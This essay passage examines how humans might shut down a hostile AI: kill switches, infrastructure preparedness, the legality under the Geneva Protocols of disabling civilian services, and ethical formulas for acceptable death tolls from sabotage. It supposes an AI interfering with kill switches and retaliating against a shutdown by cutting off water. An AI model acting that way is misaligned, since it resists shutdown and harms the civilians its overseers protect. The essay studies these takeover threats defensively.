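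*Non technical strategies for confronting a human level AI*, an online essay, argues for "kill switches" that would let company leaders, developers and several politicians each shut down an AI company's data centres. It also recommends testing the switches regularly. Having more holders would make it harder for the AI to stop all of them from acting, but one careless or corrupt holder could turn off a service that people needed. The proposed switches would work remotely, which would expose them to interference by the AI. Some of RAND's players preferred switches built physically into the equipment, and players in two runs worried about security and civil rights.

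If the AI also ran the waterworks, it could respond to a selective shutdown by cutting off people's water. Staff would then need controls that worked without the AI and enough practice to run the pumps themselves. Even the reduced supply that German waterworks expected to manage on emergency power would prevent many deaths, so staff would not have to match the AI's performance. They would probably lose these skills within a few years without practice, so an operator that let the skills lapse to save money would make a later shutdown deadlier.

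Stockpiles raise *T*ₕ only if they include whatever would run out first. Suppose the AI can last 14 days, while a region has water for five days, essential medicines for ten and food for 20. Doubling the food stocks would not help. If the region stored enough fuel and medicine to keep water and treatment going for 21 days, food would become the limit at day 20, and people would outlast the AI by six days. In reality the weakest supply still matters most, but no single day marks the end because people die from each shortage at a different pace.

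Preparation could also keep an AI from taking over the services. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, another online essay, discusses a RAND paper that is more optimistic than Vermeer's about protecting infrastructure from a superintelligent AI. The essay points out that defences good enough to stop a hostile AI would also work against people who used a powerful AI to seize control. Nobody knows whether such defences are possible, so preparations would still have to include water, medicine and trained staff.

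These measures are harder to pay for than to plan. A data centre's owner can recover the cost of a power plant by opening the centre sooner, but a waterworks earns nothing from storing a third week of fuel that it may never use. Unless governments pay for reserves or require them, data centres' ability to withstand an outage will probably grow faster than people's.

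## Legal and moral arguments about harming one's own population

A treaty allows a government to flood its own farmland to stop an invader, but only under narrow conditions that a resistance fighting a hostile AI would probably not meet. The treaty also sets no limit on how many people may die as a result. A short calculation can produce a limit, but it relies on probabilities that nobody knows, and it treats all deaths alike, which many philosophers reject.

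### What Article 54 forbids

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, adds to the Geneva Conventions' rules for wars between states. Most countries have joined it, though the United States has not. Article 54 (ICRC, *Additional Protocol I of 1977*) bans starving civilians as a method of warfare. It also forbids the parties to "attack, destroy, remove or render useless" things that civilians need to survive, such as crops, livestock and drinking water works, when the purpose is to deny people food or water.

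The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, reads the list broadly. According to its *International Humanitarian Law and the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflicts* (2024), the list can include fuel, as well as energy and communications systems that the food or water supply depends on. The ban covers disabling these objects even if engineers could later reverse the damage, so switching off a waterworks is not exempt just because it does less lasting harm than blowing it up. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Objects indispensable to the survival of the civilian population* adds that the ban also covers disabling them by computer.

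States disagree about how much the purpose matters. Some hold that the ban covers only acts meant to deny people water, so it would not apply to a resistance that cut the power to stop computers. The ICRC argues that, whatever the purpose, nobody may do anything that can be expected to leave civilians so short of food or water that they starve or have to move. By the German timetable, a general blackout could do that within about a week.

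### The exception for a country under invasion

Paragraph 5 of the article lifts the ban for a party defending its national territory against invasion, but only in a part of that territory it still controls and only if "imperative military necessity" requires the destruction. Dannenbaum (2023), in *What International Humanitarian Law Says About the Nova Kakhovka Dam*, calls this the "sole and very narrow exception". The dam broke in June 2023 in Russian-occupied Ukraine. Neither side could have used the exception, because the land was not Russia's national territory and Ukraine did not control it.

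If a hostile AI ran a country's waterworks, the government could lawfully destroy them only while it still controlled them, when the need would be hardest to prove. By the time the need was obvious, the government might have lost the control that the law requires.

Countries also differ on how much harm the exception allows. ICRC's *Practice Relating to Rule 54* collects their military manuals. Israel's 1998 manual allowed a retreating army to scorch its own country's land even if this hurt people on its own side. Under Canada's manuals, the destruction should not starve civilians or force them to leave. The British manual gives flooding low-lying land as an example of what a defender might do. A Swiss manual of 1987 and a Colombian one of 1995 forbid scorched earth. Canada's rule would let a government flood pasture but not shut down a grid that a whole country needed for its food and water.

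### Whether a resistance could use it

Only a "Party to the conflict" can use the exception. The Protocol requires a party's armed forces to have a responsible command and a system of discipline, which scattered cells of saboteurs would lack.

The negotiators also seem to have had only states in mind. Latsyba and Hryshko, in *Study on Interpreting "Attack" on Protected Objects*, trace the drafting of a related article that protects dams. Belgium and the Netherlands wanted states to keep the right to destroy dams on their own territory. Delegates who supported them spoke of a country under attack or facing an invader, and nobody proposed extending the right to an occupier. India opposed any exception because it thought civilians' survival could not be guaranteed if one were allowed.

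A resistance would have a better case for using the exception if it fought under a government, even one in exile, because the Protocol covers forces whose government the enemy does not recognise. But it would still have to control the territory. If the conflict counted as a civil war, Additional Protocol II would apply instead, and it has no equivalent of paragraph 5. The ban binds armed groups even though they cannot sign treaties, according to Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Protected objects and property*. A private resistance would therefore probably have to obey the ban without being able to use the exception.

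All of these rules assume human enemies. A court might decide that a fight with an AI was not an armed conflict, and saboteurs would then face ordinary criminal law. They could plead that they had killed some people to save many more, but English law has rejected that defence to murder since 1884, when judges convicted two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy.

### Proportionality when the victims are one's own people

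Even an attack on a proper military target is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The ICRC counts indirect harm that planners could reasonably foresee, so planners would have to include harm to dialysis patients and people made ill by dirty water. It also rejects treating a whole grid as one target, because each part must itself contribute to the enemy's military action. When several targets offer a similar advantage, the Protocol requires attackers to choose the one that endangers civilians least, which favours a selective shutdown.

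The proportionality rule less clearly protects people from their own side. The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", and the ICRC's legal casebook distinguishes between rules that limit what a party may do to property it controls and rules that limit what its enemy may do to that property. A government that wrecked its own waterworks might not be carrying out an "attack", though it would still have duties under human rights law. However, the Protocol's rules on attacks explicitly cover a country's own territory when an enemy controls it. Sabotaging a grid controlled by a hostile AI would be closer to that case, so the proportionality rule would probably apply.

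Lawyers have never agreed on how many deaths a given military advantage can justify, and courts judge commanders by what they could have believed at the time. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg cleared the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway. He had been wrong about how closely Soviet troops were following him, but the judges accepted that he had honestly thought the destruction was necessary.

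### How many deaths could sabotage justify?

Let *p* be the chance that the AI kills everyone if nobody acts, *q* the chance that it does so after sabotage, and *f* the share of people the sabotage kills. With a population of *N*, the expected number of survivors is (1 − *p*)*N* without sabotage and (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)*N* with it. Sabotage therefore raises the expected number of survivors only if

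(1 − *q*)(1 − *f*) > 1 − *p*,

which rearranges to

*f* < (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*).

Suppose the risk without sabotage, *p*, is 0.5 and sabotage lowers it to 0.3. The limit on the share of the population that sabotage may kill is then 0.2 / 0.7, or about 29 percent, which is about 2.3 billion people worldwide. If sabotage lowers the risk only to 0.45, the limit is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9 percent, which is about 750 million people. Even if sabotage removed the risk completely, the limit would equal *p*, so a 10 percent risk could never justify killing more than 10 percent of people.

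The calorie budget for a worldwide collapse left 7 to 55 percent of people without enough food, depending on the assumptions, so it does not show whether sabotage on that scale would pass. A smaller blackout that killed half the people on a continent of 500 million would be horrific, but it could pass easily because *f* would be only 3 percent of the world's population.

The formula includes only the number of people alive at the end. RAND's test for an electromagnetic pulse also includes whether the survivors could still respond to what the AI did next. If they could not, *q* would be higher than the planners had hoped.

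### If the AI would keep people alive

A hostile AI might take permanent control but let people live. Sabotage would then kill people whom the AI would have spared, so the number of survivors alone could never justify it. People could justify it only if they also put a value on freedom.

Let *v* be how good life under the AI would be, on a scale where death is 0 and a free life is 1, and let *p* and *q* now be the chances of permanent loss of control. The limit becomes

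*f* < (*p* − *q*)(1 − *v*) / (1 − *q*(1 − *v*)).

| Life under the AI, with *p* = 0.5 | Limit if *q* = 0.3 | Limit if *q* = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| As bad as death (*v* = 0) | 29% | 9% |
| Half as good as a free life (*v* = 0.5) | 12% | 3% |
| Slightly worse than a free life (*v* = 0.8) | 4% | 1% |

People would disagree about *v* at least as much as about the probabilities. Some would rather die than live under an AI, but that gives them no obvious right to choose for a neighbour who would rather live.

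### Added risk and unknown odds

Sabotage could also make extinction more likely, for example by provoking the AI or by leading a nuclear power to think it was under attack. Let *s* be the share of the original danger that sabotage removes and *r* the new risk it adds, so that

*q* = *p*(1 − *s*) + *r*.

If the risk without sabotage, *p*, is 0.5, sabotage that removes 40 percent of it and adds none leaves a risk, *q*, of 0.3. The limit on the share of the population the blackout may kill is then 29 percent. If the sabotage also adds a risk of 0.15, *q* is 0.45 and the limit falls to 9 percent. If it adds 0.2, *q* equals *p* and the limit is zero. If it adds more than 0.2, sabotage would be a mistake even if the blackout killed nobody.

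Small errors in *p* and *q* can change the limit a great deal. Suppose a resistance believes that *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.3, but each could be wrong by 0.1 in either direction. The limit could then be anywhere from zero, if both are really 0.4, to 50 percent, if *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.2. A planner could use average estimates only if the death toll and the chance of success were unrelated. They are probably related, because the widest blackout would be the most likely to stop the AI and would also kill the most people.

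Waiting could make *p* clearer, but it could also raise *q*.

### Giving weight to future generations

In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing.

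Adding *V* future lives to the calculation, each counting as much as a present one, multiplies the original limit by 1 + *V*/*N*. With *p* at 0.5, the limit reaches 100 percent at about 20 billion future lives if *q* is 0.3, and at about 82 billion if *q* is 0.45. Any death toll would then be acceptable as long as enough people survived to rebuild.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that Earth alone could support at least 10 quadrillion future lives. With that many lives at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by less than one in a million would outweigh the deaths of nearly everyone now alive. Bostrom also counted a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, so on this view, preventing an AI from keeping people alive but powerless could justify similar losses. However, he proposed giving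 priority to avoiding such catastrophes as a rule of thumb, not an absolute principle.

This view does not always favour sabotage. A blackout that killed 90 percent of people might leave too few survivors for humanity to recover, and even a slight increase in that risk would count heavily against sabotage because so many future lives are at stake. Critics also object that nobody can estimate a one-in-a-million change in such a risk, so someone could use the argument to excuse almost any atrocity by claiming that it reduced the risk by that much.

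### Reasons each victim could accept

Contractualists judge acts by principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and they hold that small benefits to many people cannot add up to outweigh a grave harm to one. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped in a television transmitter room and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing the technician would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Scanlon argued that their combined annoyance could not justify leaving the technician there, because no single viewer had a complaint as serious as the technician's.

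The comparison is harder when either choice leads to deaths. One approach, which Johann Frick defended in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), is to judge an action by each person's prospects before it is taken. On this view, a vaccine that will kill a few children who can't be identified in advance can be acceptable if it makes every child safer.

Sabotage would make some people safer and put others at greater risk. With *p* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.3, the chance of survival for a healthy farm worker with a 2 percent risk of dying in the blackout would rise from 50 to about 69 percent. For a dialysis patient who was almost certain to die in the blackout, it would fall from 50 percent to nearly zero. The patient has the stronger complaint, so the sabotage looks wrong even though it could save billions of lives. But if *p* were 0.95, the patient would lose only a 5 percent chance of living,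 while the farm worker would gain 64 percentage points. The farm worker would then have the stronger complaint, against doing nothing.

### Killing people and failing to save them

Many people think it is worse to kill someone than to let someone die. In a 1967 article, Philippa Foot described a hospital that could save five patients by making a gas, but making it would release deadly fumes into the room of a sixth patient who could not be moved. Foot thought the hospital must not make the gas, even though nobody wanted the sixth patient to die, because the duty not to harm is generally stronger than the duty to help.

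The saboteurs are in a similar position, since they would not want the people on ventilators to die either. Someone who considered causing a death ten times worse than failing to prevent one would divide the formula's limits by ten, to about 3 percent and 1 percent.

It also matters who was providing the help. Jeff McMahan argued in 1993 that people who withdraw aid they were providing may only be letting someone die, whereas people who remove aid that someone else provides usually kill. A pump operator who goes on strike therefore has a better defence than a stranger who wrecks the pumps, even if the same households lose their water. But many people think operators have a special duty to those who rely on them, which weakens that defence.

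In 2006, Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners to save people on the ground. The court rejected the argument that the passengers would have died anyway, holding that the state could not treat innocent people as mere objects, even if they had only minutes to live. Defenders of sabotage could make a similar argument about its victims, but it would be even weaker, because at a *p* of 0.5 those victims would have had an even chance of surviving without the sabotage.

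Others accept that the ban on killing innocent people can be overridden when the alternative is terrible enough. Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), allowed this in a "supreme emergency", such as an imminent Nazi victory, but thought that leaders who overrode the ban would still bear guilt for the killing. Saboteurs who acted on a guess about the AI's intentions would have trouble showing that the danger was imminent.

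### Who could decide for billions?

An elected government has some authority to risk its own citizens' lives, but not those of people in other countries. The United Nations Security Council could claim wider authority, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. A resistance would have no mandate unless people had agreed in advance to let it act.

A vote would not fully solve the problem. If everyone voted according to their own chance of survival, healthy people could form a majority for a blackout that was almost certain to kill the sick. Children and future generations could not vote. Before a crisis, people could at least vote on rules for a shutdown, including who could order one and which services must stay on. They would then choose without knowing whether they would be healthy or on dialysis when the crisis came.

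Letting any group decide for itself is dangerous even if every group means well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg pointed out that when many people can each take an action alone, the one who most overestimates its benefits is likely to take it. If 20 groups could each black out a continent, and each had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding to, the chance that at least one would do it would be 64 percent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommended that such groups defer to a shared decision, but that would be hard to arrange in secret on networks the AI controlled.

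### Who would bear the losses

The risks would be very unequal, which an average death toll does not show. The old, the sick and city dwellers would suffer first, while wealthier households could buy generators or leave.

Counting years of life lost instead of deaths gives less weight to the deaths of old people. If sabotage killed 4 percent of a population, and the victims had an average of ten years left compared with 40 for the whole population, it would take away only 1 percent of the population's remaining years. Counting this way would make the sabotage easier to justify, but many people would see it as discrimination. It would also make a blackout that spread disease through dirty water much harder to justify, since young children would be among the first to die.

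Sabotage might harm poor countries on another continent that import grain and had no say in the decision. The ICRC acknowledges that the laws of war focus mainly on people in the countries at war or directly affected by military operations, so these laws would offer the importing countries little protection. The ICRC asks warring parties to act urgently when a conflict threatens food supplies elsewhere, but it sets no limit on the hunger they may cause there.

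A resistance could reduce the unfairness, and lower *f*, by exempting dialysis clinics and grain ports and by giving warning. But every exemption would leave some electricity that the AI might use, and any warning to patients would also alert the AI.
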